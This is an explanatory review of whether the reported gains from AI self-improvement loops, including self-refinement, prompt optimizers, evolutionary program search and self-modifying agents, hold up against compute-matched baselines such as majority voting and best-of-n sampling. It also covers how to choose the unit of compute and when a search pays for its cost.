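# Do claimed gains from AI self-improvement survive compute-matched baselines?

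## What self-improvement loops do and what an equal-compute test is

A self-improvement loop scores or criticises a language model's output and feeds that assessment back so that the model can produce a better version. The output may be an answer to a question, the instructions for a task, a computer program, or the code of an agent, which is a language model that can act through tools such as a file editor. Researchers have published many such loops and usually report that the loop scores higher than a single try by the same model. But a loop also uses far more compute than a single try, and extra compute raises scores even without feedback. An equal-compute test gives a simpler method the same compute budget as the loop and compares the results.

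A language model is a program that continues text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. The input text is the prompt, and one exchange of prompt and response is a call. The model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and the software usually draws from them at random, so the same prompt can produce different responses. An evaluator is a program or test that scores a candidate, such as an answer key or the tests included with a piece of software. Held-out data are examples that were not used to produce or choose the candidate, so they give a fairer estimate of how it will do on new cases.

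### The four kinds of loop

In self-refinement, a model drafts a single answer, writes a criticism of it, and revises it in response, repeating the criticism and revision for a few rounds. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a program to add the numbers from 1 to N. The model's first version added them one at a time. The criticism was that this was slow and that the formula N(N + 1)/2 could be used instead, which the second version did. Across seven tasks, the loop beat the same models' one-step output by about 20 percentage points on average, but by at most 0.2 points on mathematics problems.

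A prompt optimizer searches for better instructions, which are then used for every later question of the same type. The optimizer in *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) runs a system on a few training examples, shows a model the transcripts with scores and error messages, and asks it for a revised prompt. The revision joins the pool of candidates if it scores better than the prompt it was based on. In one question-answering system, the starting prompt for the second search query was a single line asking for a query. The optimized prompt fills most of a page and includes guidance that, for instance, if the first search found the population of a small parish and the question concerns the wider region, the next query should target the region.

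Evolutionary program search keeps a population of programs. At each step, a model receives some of the better ones in its prompt and writes a new variant, which the evaluator runs and scores. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) illustrates this with circle packing, where the aim is to fit a given number of circles into a unit square without overlap and maximize the sum of their radii. A program outputs a list of centres and radii, which is easy to check, so the evaluator is highly reliable.

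A self-modifying agent rewrites its own code, and the rewritten version may make the next change. The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) lists prompts, tools, memory and orchestration code among the things such a loop can alter. These are parts of the scaffold, the code and prompts around a model that determine which calls it makes and how their results are combined. The model itself usually stays fixed. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with a coding agent that had two tools and ran 80 rounds of self-modification. Over those rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, rose from 20% to 50%. One change let the agent view selected lines of a file instead of only the whole file. Another made it attempt a task several times and had a model pick the best attempt, which uses more computing on each task.

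### Why extra attempts raise scores

Suppose a model solves a certain problem with probability p on any one attempt, and a reliable checker can recognise a correct solution. If the attempts are independent, all n of them fail with probability (1 − p)^n. So the chance that at least one succeeds, and that the checker finds it, is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a model has a p = 0.2 chance of solving a problem on each attempt and makes n = 7 independent attempts, the chance that all of them fail is 0.8^7, or about 0.21. The chance of success therefore rises from 0.2 to about 0.79, even though the model itself has not improved. This is the simplest case of best-of-n, which draws n independent attempts and keeps the one that the evaluator scores highest.

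The effect is large in practice. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave the model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct the software issues in SWE-bench Lite. It solved 15.9% of them with one attempt each. With 250 independent attempts it solved 56%, at a time when the best system limited to a single attempt managed 43%. (The 56% counts an issue as solved if any attempt passes the project's tests, so it assumes that whoever uses the method has those tests to hand when choosing.)

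Many tasks have no checker. The usual substitute is a majority vote, also called self-consistency, which *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) introduced. The model is prompted to reason step by step, many lines of reasoning are sampled independently, and the most common final answer is returned. With 40 samples per question, the score of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%.

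Majority voting gains less from extra attempts than checking does, and it can do worse than a single attempt. If a model makes seven independent attempts, each right with probability p, the vote succeeds when at least four are right. The probability of this is the sum of C(7, k) p^k (1 − p)^(7 − k) for k from 4 to 7, where C(7, k) is the number of ways to pick which k attempts are right. This is about 0.71 at p = 0.6, but only about 0.29 at p = 0.4, which is worse than a single attempt. Voting amplifies the model's usual result, so on a problem the model usually gets wrong, more votes make a wrong answer more likely.

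Real questions have more than two possible answers, which helps voting somewhat. If the errors scatter, the correct answer can be the most common one even when it turns up less than half the time. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but the vote returned the correct answer on 45%. The vote's accuracy had mostly stopped improving by 64 samples. At least one of the 256 answers was correct on 88% of the problems, so on many problems the model produced the right answer but a wrong one won the vote.

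### Where the independence assumption fails

Both calculations assume that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance p of success. This is nearly true for repeated draws from one model on one problem with one prompt. Bay and Yearick compared five separate sampling sessions and found almost no drift in a problem's success rate between sessions.

The formula overestimates the share of problems solved when p is an average over a whole benchmark, as published scores are. Problems differ in difficulty, so a failed attempt is evidence that the problem is hard and that the next attempt will fail too. If a model has a 0.4 chance of solving each of half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average is 0.2, as before. Seven attempts with a checker then solve about 49% of the problems, whereas the formula with p = 0.2 predicts 79%. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) sets out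 the correct procedure, which is to apply the formula to each problem with its own probability and then average the results. Bay and Yearick prove that this average can never exceed the formula's result for the mean probability. Using an average is also misleading for voting. A model that is always right on 60% of problems and always wrong on the others has an average of 0.6 but gains nothing from seven votes.

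On actual benchmarks, success rises much more slowly than the simple formula predicts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gets about 27% of single attempts right on MATH, a collection of competition problems. At that rate, the formula predicts near-certain success within 100 attempts, but Brown and colleagues measured 82.9%, and only 98.4% with 10,000 attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why. On any single problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, but the benchmark average improves only as a power law because the problems still unsolved are increasingly those with tiny success rates.

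It follows that nobody can work out a repeated-sampling baseline from a single-attempt score. One has to run it.

### The right opponent for each loop

A self-refinement loop with three rounds of criticism makes seven calls: one draft, three criticisms and three rewrites. If the last version is better than the first, that might be because criticism helps, or because seven calls do better than one. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, therefore puts the loop up against independent attempts with a majority vote. A seven-call loop should face roughly seven attempts, and comparing it with one attempt settles very little. ("Roughly", because calls differ in length; Mirzaei matches the methods on the tokens they generate.)

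Another of Mirzaei's comparisons shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. On GSM8K, a model with 3 billion parameters scored 83.3% with a single attempt and 86.7% with debate. But debate used about nine times as many tokens, and a plain majority vote using that many tokens scored 89.0%. Debate therefore showed no gain over the compute-matched baseline, although the test had 150 questions and the gap between debate and voting is too small to be sure that voting is better.

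Majority vote is a suitable baseline for self-refinement because both produce an answer, and different attempts at the same question can produce the same answer. Two prompts or programs are rarely identical, so the baseline for a loop that produces them has to select by score.

The natural baseline for a prompt optimizer is generate-and-select. In the version used in *Simplicity Goes Far* (Chen, 2026), a model sees a few randomly chosen training examples and proposes a prompt, an evaluator scores the prompt on validation data, and the procedure keeps the best one so far. The model never learns why an earlier prompt failed. Chen wants this control because elaborate optimizers contain the same propose-and-pick step, so a reported gain may combine the effect of their additional components with that of a larger sampling budget.

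The equal-compute baseline for evolutionary program search is independent sampling, which means sending the same prompt many times, running every program the model returns, and keeping the best. Gideoni and colleagues add a second baseline for problems that seem to need step-by-step construction. It shows the model a few earlier programs, chosen at random from those that ran without error, so the model can build on previous work but isn't steered toward higher-scoring programs.

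The equivalent for a self-modifying agent is to have the original agent rewrite its original code 80 times independently, test every version and keep the best, instead of running 80 rounds in which changes accumulate. Zhang and colleagues ran a different control, in which the original agent makes every modification but the modifications still accumulate. That control isolates the value of having an improved agent do the rewriting, whereas independent rewrites would show whether accumulation helps at all.

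### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say that a self-improvement loop works may be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence. They may mean that its final product is good, that the loop reached that product with less compute than a simple method would have used, or that the loop has made further improvement easier.

The quality of a loop's product is the easiest claim to establish, because it doesn't depend on how much compute the search used. The density of a circle packing can be measured directly. Prompts and agents have to be tested on held-out data, since the top score among many candidates is partly due to luck. Equal-compute baselines test the claim about how efficiently the loop uses compute, and a loop can fail that test even when its product is excellent.

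The strongest claim, and the one closest to the everyday meaning of "self-improvement", is that improvement makes further improvement easier. *Hyperagents* (2026) makes this claim explicitly, describing a system that is "improving its own ability to improve". Its evidence is a qualitative reading of the code changes, which include routines for measuring performance and carrying knowledge across generations. Zhang and colleagues assume a similar link, reasoning that changing one's own code is a coding task, so an agent that codes better should also be better at changing itself. That is plausible, but it can fail. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) built a program that improves other programs and applied it to itself. They point out that a version that does better on ordinary tasks need not be better at optimizing itself.

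*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI that proposed 99 rewrites of a research agent over eight days and accepted seven. The final agent matched or beat the company's own human-engineered agent on four held-out benchmarks, which is good evidence that the final agent is strong. During the search, every version had the same dollar budget per task, so the gains there did not come from agents spending more. However, that budget excludes the cost of the search itself. To judge the search as well as the agent it produced, one would want to know how 99 independent rewrites of the starting agent would have performed.

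Srikanth and colleagues tested the claim about further improvement with what they call an ignition test. They had an improved agent from partway through the run propose further rewrites, and compared it with the human-engineered agent in the same role. Each agent had three runs of 50 steps from the same starting point. The average final grades were 0.780 for the improved agent and 0.782 for the human-engineered one, a result they call inconclusive.

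## The main views on where the gains come from

Researchers who study self-improvement loops mostly agree that a loop scores higher than a single try. They disagree about why. Write A for the score of a single attempt, L for the score of the loop, and S for the score of a simpler method with the loop's budget, such as a majority vote or the best of many independent samples. Then

L − A = (S − A) + (L − S).

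The left side is the gain that papers usually report. S − A is the gain from extra attempts without feedback, and L − S is the additional gain from the loop.

On the sampling view, S − A is nearly the whole gain. On the feedback view, L − S is substantial, at least on hard problems. On the setup view, a better problem formulation or prompt raises both S and L by much more than L − S. On the noise view, most experiments measure L − S too imprecisely to support a conclusion. These views are partly compatible, and several researchers hold more than one.

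### Most of the gain is extra sampling

Mirzaei states the sampling view bluntly: "Spending tokens to reconsider an answer is a worse use of them" than making another attempt. Mirzaei was testing an earlier claim by Wang and others (not the group that introduced majority voting). Wang's group compared reasoning methods at matched budgets and concluded that a majority vote with comparable compute "frequently outperforms reasoning strategies proposed in the literature". Their models included GPT-4, so the evidence for this view doesn't come only from the small models that Mirzaei used.

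There is a good argument for voting over independent attempts besides the extra chances to answer correctly. In self-refinement, the model reviews its own work, so if it misread the question while drafting, it may well misread it again while reviewing. A fresh attempt has some chance of reading it correctly. Counting votes also doesn't require judging whether an answer is right, since, as Mirzaei says, "a tally does not have to recognise anything". Independent attempts can also run in parallel, while each round of criticism has to wait for the one before.

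Chen extends the view to prompt optimizers, finding that proposing prompts and picking the best can "recover much of heavier optimizers' performance" on structured and instruction-following tasks. Chen tentatively suggests that a capable model can already write a decent prompt when given a few examples of the task, so reflection or evolution adds little.

Both authors limit their claims. Mirzaei tested only mathematics problems with checkable answers, on models of up to 7 billion parameters, a setting that favours majority voting. On tasks such as summarizing a document, where voting doesn't work, Mirzaei allows that self-criticism may well beat the remaining, weaker alternatives. Chen concedes that reflection keeps an advantage on some reasoning-heavy tasks, and that the comparison with the GEPA optimizer used unequal budgets and single runs.

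This view would be hard to defend if self-refinement with no outside information beat a majority vote that used the same number of tokens, on several models and by more than the margin of error. Mirzaei also gives a warning sign that would appear earlier. A model choosing the best of its own answers sometimes overrules the majority, and the sign would be that it is right more often than the majority in those cases, which it must be for choosing to beat a majority vote.

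### Feedback reaches what independent attempts miss

In independent sampling, every attempt starts from the same prompt, so even the thousandth makes no use of earlier failures. Agrawal and colleagues think this wastes a model's ability to read, and argue that "the interpretable nature of language often provides a much richer learning medium" than sparse numerical rewards. For example, a score of zero shows only that a program failed, while the compiler's error message may show where.

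A loop that keeps partial progress could need far fewer model calls than independent sampling. Suppose a good program needs five separate ideas, and each call to the model has a 0.1 chance of producing any given one. An independent attempt contains all five with probability 0.1^5, so success takes about 100,000 attempts on average. A loop that looks for one idea at a time and keeps each one it finds needs about ten calls per idea, or fifty in total. But this assumes that the evaluator gives a higher score for every idea added. If only the complete program scores anything, the loop has no basis for choosing which ideas to keep, and its advantage disappears.

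Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim in *AlphaEvolve*, their paper on Google DeepMind's evolutionary program search of the same name. They credit feedback with "the discovery of candidates that are substantially different from the initial candidate pool". Their best-known result is a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with fewer multiplications than Strassen's 1969 algorithm needs. The discovery alone can't show how independent sampling would have done, though it makes their belief in feedback understandable.

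ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind by Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, aims to need fewer samples. To do this, as Beck, Ogren and Kobren explain in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (2026), it carefully selects which programs to build on, maintains separate sub-populations and rejects candidates too similar to earlier ones.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that lasting progress in self-modifying agents depends both on the agent rewriting itself and on what they call open-ended exploration, which means keeping an archive of earlier agents, including mediocre ones, because a change that achieves little now may make a valuable one possible later. Srikanth and colleagues, who built AIDE², instead emphasise giving every version the same budget, which they say "constrains improvements to arise from a better algorithm".

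Supporters of this view make several concessions. Agrawal and colleagues report that most of their optimizer's rollouts go to validation, which only serves to choose among candidates. Much of the budget therefore goes to the same selection step that Chen isolates, although they take the small number of remaining rollouts as a sign of how much reflection can learn from a few examples. Zhang and colleagues note that people designed the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents, and that the agent can't change them. AlphaEvolve works only where a program can score the candidates.

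Beck and colleagues take a position between the sampling and feedback views. Their method, Hill Sampling, asks a model for many independent edits of the best program so far, and replaces that program whenever an edit scores at least as well. They found that this beat repeated sampling on some problems, without needing archives or mechanisms to promote diversity. So building on earlier work may help, as the feedback view holds, but may take a simpler method than that view assumes.

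The feedback view would be much weaker if independent sampling, using the same model, prompt and evaluator, continued to match a loop as the budget grew. A tie with sequential conditioned sampling, which builds on randomly chosen earlier programs, would weaken it less, because that would be evidence against selecting by score but not against building on earlier work.

### The gain is real but belongs to the setup

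Before a loop starts, someone has to decide what counts as a candidate, what to tell the model and how to score the results. Gideoni and colleagues argue that these decisions matter more than the loop. On mathematical problems, they write, "the search space matters far more than the exact search algorithm". The search space is the set of candidates that the formulation and evaluator allow, so it limits what any method can find. When they reformulated one problem, the best known bound improved more than ten times as much as it had from searching under the old formulation.

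Hints in the prompt affect how quickly a search finds good solutions. ShinkaEvolve's default prompt for circle packing states the best known result, recommends paying attention to the corners and edges of the square, and names a software package for the optimization. A method that starts without these hints will look less efficient even if its search is just as good.

Some of the best evidence for the setup view comes from work with AlphaEvolve. In Novikov and colleagues' overview diagram, a human defines the "What?" and AlphaEvolve works out the "How?". *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), which applies the system to many mathematical problems, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts work with AlphaEvolve, describes months of effort to find the constraints and rewards that would guide it to valid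 solutions. This is good evidence that the setup takes a lot of human work, but it doesn't show how much of the final score comes from the setup. Measuring that requires varying the setup and the search independently.

Gideoni and colleagues accept that the discoveries are likely valuable in themselves, and that some components can matter in particular domains, such as textual feedback in machine learning competitions. Beck and colleagues found mixed evidence for the claim about hints. Removing the initial prompt and code made no difference to their results on circle packing but worsened them on one of Paul Erdős's combinatorial problems.

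The setup view overlaps with the others. Gideoni and colleagues also hold much of the sampling view, because their simple baselines match the elaborate systems. Robert Lange, ShinkaEvolve's first author, helped them with its runs, which lessens the worry that critics of a system would run it badly.

Two kinds of result would be strong evidence against the setup view. One is a search method that clearly beats another across many problems when both use the same formulations, prompts and evaluators. The other is a loop that improves its own setup, since the loop would then be responsible for the resulting gains. AIDE² provides a small example of the second kind. One task's scoring script crashed whenever any test case failed, and the final agent included a patch for it. But repairing existing code is a much smaller achievement than finding a better formulation of a mathematical problem.

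### The usual experiments are too small and noisy to say

A typical paper on evolutionary program search runs each method once, or perhaps three times, and ranks the methods by their scores. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, warn that "the common protocol can name the wrong winner". On one of their tasks, the strategy that ranked last on a single run ranked first when they took the best of forty runs.

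Such reversals are expected when some methods are more erratic than others. A steady method will win most single runs against one that usually does poorly but occasionally does very well. Over forty runs, the erratic method will probably have at least one of its good runs, which puts it ahead when methods are ranked by their best result. Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things, and one run per method is enough to estimate only the single-run ranking, and not very reliably.

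Researchers in the other camps give further reasons for doubt. Mirzaei agrees with the conclusion of Wang and others but criticises them for reporting no confidence intervals. Srikanth and colleagues warn that in a self-modifying system "a single noisy comparison can derail the outer loop's subsequent search", because later rewrites build on an agent that was accepted by luck. Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem. The noise view therefore weakens the evidence for the sampling and setup views as well as for feedback.

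The noise view has limits. Oved and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol costs much more than the usual one, which is a serious obstacle when a single run is already expensive. They also compare evolutionary strategies mainly with each other and include independent sampling only as a reference line, so their reversals don't show whether evolution beats sampling. And a large enough gap will show up even in a small experiment. The noise view would look overstated if people repeated the published comparisons with many runs each and mostly got the same rankings.

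### Where the views part

The views lead to different answers to seven questions. The first question is what counts as equal compute, because S has no definite value until someone chooses the unit of the budget. Most of these researchers have studied only one or two kinds of loop, so some entries in the table are inferences from their views rather than predictions they have published.

| Question | Sampling view | Feedback view | Setup view | Noise view |
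|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as equal compute? | Every token, including those spent on criticism | The scarce resource, often evaluations | Equal budgets are not enough: prompts and formulations must match | The number of runs is part of the budget |
| Does revising an answer beat trying again? | No, if the model has only its own judgement to go on | Yes, if the criticism carries new information | It depends on whether the task comes with a good checker | Many differences are smaller than the margin of error |
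| Do prompt optimizers beat generate-and-select? | Seldom at equal cost | Yes, especially where transcripts show what went wrong | Not by much, given the same examples and scoring | The order will change between runs |
| Does evolving programs beat sampling them independently? | They come out about level | Evolution pulls ahead on problems that need several steps | Both approach the same ceiling | The winner depends on the number of runs |
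| How much of the gain comes from the setup? | Some, but it raises the baseline as well | Some, and the loop adds to it | Most of it | Single runs can't separate the two |
| Do winning candidates hold up? | Less well the more candidates there were to choose from | Yes, because the loop finds general lessons | Yes, if the evaluator measures the right thing | Many scores will shrink and some rankings will flip |
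| Do self-modifying agents get better at improving? | No: independent rewrites would do as well | Yes, because better agents write better changes | Only if they can also change the setup | Too few runs exist to tell |

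## What counts as equal compute

A self-improvement loop uses model tokens, compute to run candidates, and wall-clock time. A simpler method uses these resources in different proportions, so matching the two methods on one resource usually leaves them unequal on the others.

The choice of what to equalize can greatly change how many plain attempts a loop is compared with. In an invented example, a loop makes ten calls, each of which reads 5,000 tokens of earlier work and writes 500. A plain attempt reads a 200-token question and writes 500. Matching calls or generated tokens allows ten plain attempts, and matching total tokens allows 78. Matching dollars allows about 28 if reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one.

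### The units and what they leave out

| Unit | What it leaves out | Methods it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | Everything the model reads | Those that reread drafts, criticisms or transcripts |
| Total tokens | The lower price of reading, and the cost of running the evaluator | Those with short prompts or expensive evaluators |
| Model calls | The length of each call | Those that pack a lot into one call |
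| Proposals | All the work that precedes a finished candidate | Agents that labour over each candidate |
| Evaluator runs | The model's own work | Those that reason at length before each test |
| Dollars | Little, but prices change and differ between providers | Those that suit cheap models or discounts on repeated input |
| GPU time | Calls to a model that runs elsewhere | Those that consult the model often and train or test little |
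| Wall-clock time | The number of machines working side by side | Those that run in parallel |

The sensible measure of compute depends on which resource accounts for most of the total. For a mathematics question with no evaluator, that resource is the model's tokens. For recommender systems, the programs that rank products or songs for each user, it is often training. A single model call can propose a change to a recommender's training code, but testing the change means retraining the recommender. In the experiments in *Try Before You Evolve* (Huang, Feng and Wu, 2026), a full retraining took a median of about 4 to 13 minutes of GPU time, depending on the dataset and the type of recommender.

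*RecHarness* (2026), which describes another system for improving recommenders, accounts for GPU time unusually strictly. One search had a budget of 43,200 seconds (12 hours) and stopped after 43,165 because the remaining 35 seconds were too few to test another group of candidates. The count excludes the final test on held-out data, which seems fair because that test happens once and doesn't influence the search.

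Waiting users care about wall-clock time, but Mirzaei rejects it for comparing methods because it depends on hardware and on how much work runs in parallel. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Autonomy Belongs*, measured the effect of parallelism in their system EvoTrias, an evolutionary program search in which a coding agent writes each candidate. On a signal filter design task, working on four candidates at once instead of one cut running time by 74%. Token cost varied by less than 5% across all the levels of parallelism they tried.

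Counting calls can hide large differences in token use. *Lineage Is Memory* (Yang and Shi, 2026) compared GEPA, the prompt optimizer described earlier, with a simpler loop that shows a model up to four failures of the best prompt so far and asks for a revision. Both had the same cap on calls to the model that answers the task's questions. Across seven tasks, GEPA's median token use was 2.2 to 3.4 times as high, even when GEPA could stop early. Early stopping doesn't explain the whole difference, because on a task of classifying banking queries, neither method reached the perfect score at which it would have stopped, and GEPA still used a median of about 102,000 tokens, compared with 39,000 for the simpler loop. A likely reason is that GEPA writes longer prompts, which the model must reread for every example.

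### Matching a method against a curve

A majority vote can use any number of attempts, so its accuracy can be plotted as a curve against compute. A tested method can then be compared with the point on the curve that uses the same amount of compute. Mirzaei's procedure, which counts generated tokens, has five steps.

1. Run the tested method on 150 questions and count every token it generates, including criticisms and discarded drafts. Call the average per question c.
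2. Draw 16 independent answers to each of the same questions.
3. To estimate how a vote of N answers would do, pick N of the 16 at random, note whether the most common answer is right, and add up the lengths of those N answers. Repeat this 200 times and average. Eight values of N from 1 to 16 give the curve.
4. Find the neighbouring points on the curve whose costs, c₁ and c₂, lie on either side of c. If their accuracies are a₁ and a₂, the baseline's accuracy at cost c is a₁ + (a₂ − a₁)(c − c₁)/(c₂ − c₁).
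5. Subtract the baseline's result from the method's on each question, and average the differences. Resample the questions 10,000 times to get a confidence interval.

The third step takes 16 draws per question instead of the 52 that eight separate votes would need, because any N of 16 independent answers are themselves N independent answers. The fourth step slightly favours the tested method, because accuracy flattens out as votes are added, and a straight line between two points on such a curve runs below it. Comparing question by question matters because some questions are much harder than others. Mirzaei estimates that the intervals would be about √2 times as wide without this pairing.

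The earlier comparison by Wang and others used a looser rule. It capped every method at 20 calls or 10,000 tokens, including input tokens. Two methods can stay under such a cap even if one uses several times as much compute as the other.

The result of a comparison matched at one budget may also not hold at another. Yang and Shi point to a finding by Oved and colleagues that the ranking of evolutionary strategies can reverse as the budget changes. This is a good reason to report a curve across budgets, even for methods where producing one takes much more compute than it does for voting.

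### Counting what the model reads

Mirzaei's main figures leave out input tokens, which matters for self-judged best-of-n. In this method, the model writes eight solutions, then reads all eight and names the best. Naming one takes very little text, so judging adds few generated tokens. On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, a model with 1.5 billion parameters generated 2,369 tokens per question with this method, about as many as eight plain attempts at 297 tokens each. At that number of generated tokens, self-judged best-of-n scored 7.7 percentage points below a majority vote.

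Mirzaei then reconstructed the prompts and counted input tokens as well. Self-judged best-of-n uses 1.25 to 1.42 input tokens per output token, while plain attempts use only 0.22 to 0.37. At those ratios, the same total number of tokens would allow roughly 13 to 16 plain attempts instead of eight. The deficit of self-judged best-of-n grew from 7.7 to 9.1 points on GSM8K, and from 14.1 to 16.8 points for a 3-billion-parameter model on the competition problems of MATH-500.

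Counting an input token the same as an output token is probably too harsh, since providers usually charge less for input. A comparison in dollars would give a deficit between the two figures, because the number of plain attempts that the same money buys rises steadily as the price of input rises from zero to the price of output.

The recount changed the size of the deficits but not which method won, and for a model with 7 billion parameters the difference was indistinguishable from zero under either count. Mirzaei could not redo the figures for self-refinement or debate because the intermediate messages had not been stored. Counting input tokens would still make both methods look worse relative to plain attempts, because they reread text that plain attempts never include. Counting only generated tokens is therefore the most favourable token count for loops of this kind. A loop that loses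 by that count will still lose when input is included, whereas a narrow win might well disappear.

### Budgets that match in one unit only

The lead of Huang and colleagues' system, RecRSI, over competing systems depends heavily on the unit used to measure compute. In each round, a model proposes three changes to a recommender's training code. RecRSI trains each changed version briefly, then fully retrains only the one with the best early score. The main comparison gives every system five full retrainings and doesn't count the brief trials. With a recommender called SASRec and a dataset of CD purchases, RecRSI's final ranking score was 41.7% higher than the best competing system's.

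They then gave each system 3,600 seconds of GPU time on the same problem, which included brief trials, failed jobs and evaluations during the search. RecRSI completed eight rounds in that time, and the three competing systems completed between 11 and 20. Its lead over the best of them fell to 8.7%. The extra rounds had helped the competitors considerably. The score of one modelled on AlphaEvolve, for instance, rose from 0.0387 after five rounds to 0.0531 after 20.

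The second comparison is much fairer than the first, but Huang and colleagues state that they did not equalise the language model's tokens. This could matter, since one competitor prompts the model for critiques from simulated users before every change, and the systems ran different numbers of rounds. We can't tell from GPU seconds alone which system used the model more. Each system also ran only one search, and the reported confidence interval covers variation among the recommender's users but not among searches.

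Ai and colleagues match methods by number of proposals, giving EvoTrias and three competing program searches 50 slots each. Each slot can add at most one valid candidate. If a candidate fails to execute, the method may repair it and try again up to twice, so a run can make 50 to 150 evaluator calls. The average number of calls per run was fairly close, between about 53 and 61 depending on the method and the set of tasks.

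The larger inequality is within each slot. The competing searches write each candidate with a single model call, while EvoTrias's coding agent can read files, run checks and fix errors before submitting one. Ai and colleagues therefore ran a second test on two tasks, giving each competitor as many tokens as a 50-slot EvoTrias run used. That was enough for 102 to 158 proposals instead of 50.

EvoTrias kept the highest average on both tasks, but its lead over a system called AdaEvolve almost vanished on the signal filter. AdaEvolve's score there rose from 0.696 to 0.727, closing about 85% of the gap to EvoTrias's 0.733. On circle packing, AdaEvolve's average fell slightly, from 2.632 to 2.628, even though it made more than twice as many proposals. More proposals can't lower the best score within a run, so the drop is presumably due to luck, which can shift an average of only three runs.

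In the same set of results, Ai and colleagues matched CORAL, a system of long-running coding agents, to EvoTrias on wall-clock time because CORAL has no proposals to count. With four agents working in parallel, CORAL used about 2.8 times as many tokens as EvoTrias. An average run on the mathematical tasks cost $115.10, compared with $41.37 for EvoTrias. Matching on time therefore favours four-agent CORAL over EvoTrias, whereas counting proposals favours EvoTrias over the single-call searches. Ranking all the systems from one table of scores mixes these two definitions of equal compute.

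### How seldom the simple control appears

Both of those papers mainly compare loops with other loops. A control for the value of the loop itself would spend the same budget on random changes, or on proposals that each start from the original version. Such controls seem very rare in work on recommenders. In a separate 2026 audit, summarised in *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi examined 27 systems that rewrite the configuration or code of recommendation and ranking software. None had run an equal-budget search of either kind or reported how much its results varied across repeated searches on a sealed test set.

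The audit covers a single applied field, so its result doesn't carry over to prompt optimizers or to program search in mathematics, where Chen, as well as Gideoni and colleagues, have run such controls. Yang and Shi also have a stake in the result, since they argue for these controls in their own work. Still, zero out of 27 is striking. Expense may explain some of the omissions, but it can't always be the reason, because the five searches in Huang and colleagues' equal-GPU comparison took about five hours in total on a single GPU.

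### Search cost and running cost

So far, "the budget" has meant all the compute a method uses in an experiment. For anyone who plans to use the result, it matters whether compute is needed once or every time. Search compute is used once to find a prompt, program or agent, and running compute is used each time it is run afterwards.

The four kinds of loop use compute at different stages. Self-refinement has no search, so it uses all its compute at run time, on every question. A search for a better circle packing uses nearly all its compute during the search, because the packing is itself the goal and needs no more compute once found. Prompt optimizers and self-modifying agents use compute both to search and to run what they find. For them, a large search may be worthwhile if the result answers a million questions, but wasteful if it answers a few hundred.

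Suppose a search costs D and its product costs r_L per use, while a simpler method that needs no search reaches the same accuracy at r_S per use. After n uses, the totals are D + n·r_L and n·r_S. The search has paid for itself once

n > D / (r_S − r_L),

provided that r_L is smaller than r_S. If it isn't, the search never pays for itself.

Suppose a company's existing prompt costs $0.004 per call, and a majority vote over five calls answers 80% of customers' questions correctly for $0.02 per question. A $280 search finds a longer prompt that also reaches 80%, with one call at $0.006. This saves $0.014 per question, so the search pays for itself after 280/0.014 = 20,000 questions, or 20 days at 1,000 questions a day. If the prompt were only ever run on a 500-question benchmark, the search and calls would cost $283 in total, compared with $10 for the same accuracy from voting.

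If the simpler method also needs a search, D is the difference between the two search costs. If generate-and-select had found a prompt that was as good and as cheap to run for $80, the company would never recover the other $200.

When the two accuracies differ, one also has to put a value on being right. Let v be the value of a correct answer over a wrong one, and let L and S be the two accuracies, written as fractions. The condition becomes

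n > D / (v(L − S) + r_S − r_L),

again provided that the denominator is positive. If the company's new prompt reached 82% and a correct answer were worth an extra $0.10, the break-even point would fall from 20,000 questions to 17,500. With a high enough v, even a product that costs more to run can be worth finding.

The compute a scaffold uses per question also affects what a higher score means, even if the extra compute is acceptable. A search that selects scaffolds only by score will tend to pick ones that use more compute per question, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did. As with a seven-call self-refinement loop, the baseline for a scaffold that makes ten calls per question should be a ten-call majority vote rather than a single call. If the scaffold's calls are unusually long, the vote should instead use as many calls as fit in the same number of tokens.

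Suppose each question has two possible answers and a single attempt is right with probability 0.6. A majority vote over ten independent attempts, with ties settled by a coin toss, is right about 73% of the time. A ten-call scaffold that raises the score from 60% to 73% therefore only matches voting, which needs no search. The scaffold also takes no less compute to run, so the compute spent on the search, D, produced no gain over voting.

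When answers can't be put to a vote, as with software patches, the equivalent baseline is to run the original agent ten times independently, with the same tests available for choosing among the results. Comparisons between versions of AIDE² don't have this problem, because every version had the same dollar budget per task.

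## Whether a model gains more from revising its answer than from trying again

Revision can repair a mistake, but it can also spoil an answer that was right. Suppose a model's first answer is right with probability p, and a round of revision corrects a fraction r of the wrong answers and ruins a fraction d of the right ones. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the change in accuracy as

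(1 − p)r − pd.

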